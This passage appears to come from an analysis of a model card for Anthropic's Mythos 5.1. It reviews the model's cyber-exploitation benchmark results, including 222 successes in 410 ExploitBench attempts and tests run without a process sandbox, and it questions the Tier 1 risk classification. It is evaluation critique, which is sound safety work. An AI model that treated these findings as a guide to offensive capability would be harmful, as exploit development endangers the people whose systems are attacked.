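The card does add a test with mitigations on, ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues had explained that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench appeared the following month, and Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts. Like the Firefox test, however, ExploitBench has no process sandbox. The card also includes ExploitGym scores, but Anthropic does not state whether the mitigations were on for those runs.

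Anthropic also compares Mythos 5.1 with two cyber risk tiers from its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it uses for legal requirements. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to stay inside a system. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although it thinks the model is approaching Tier 2.

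Neither description mentions hardened targets, so the missing sandbox is not in itself a reason to keep a model in Tier 1. Anthropic's stated reason is that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". The Firefox test and ExploitBench both supply known bugs, so they are poorly suited to finding out whether that is still true.
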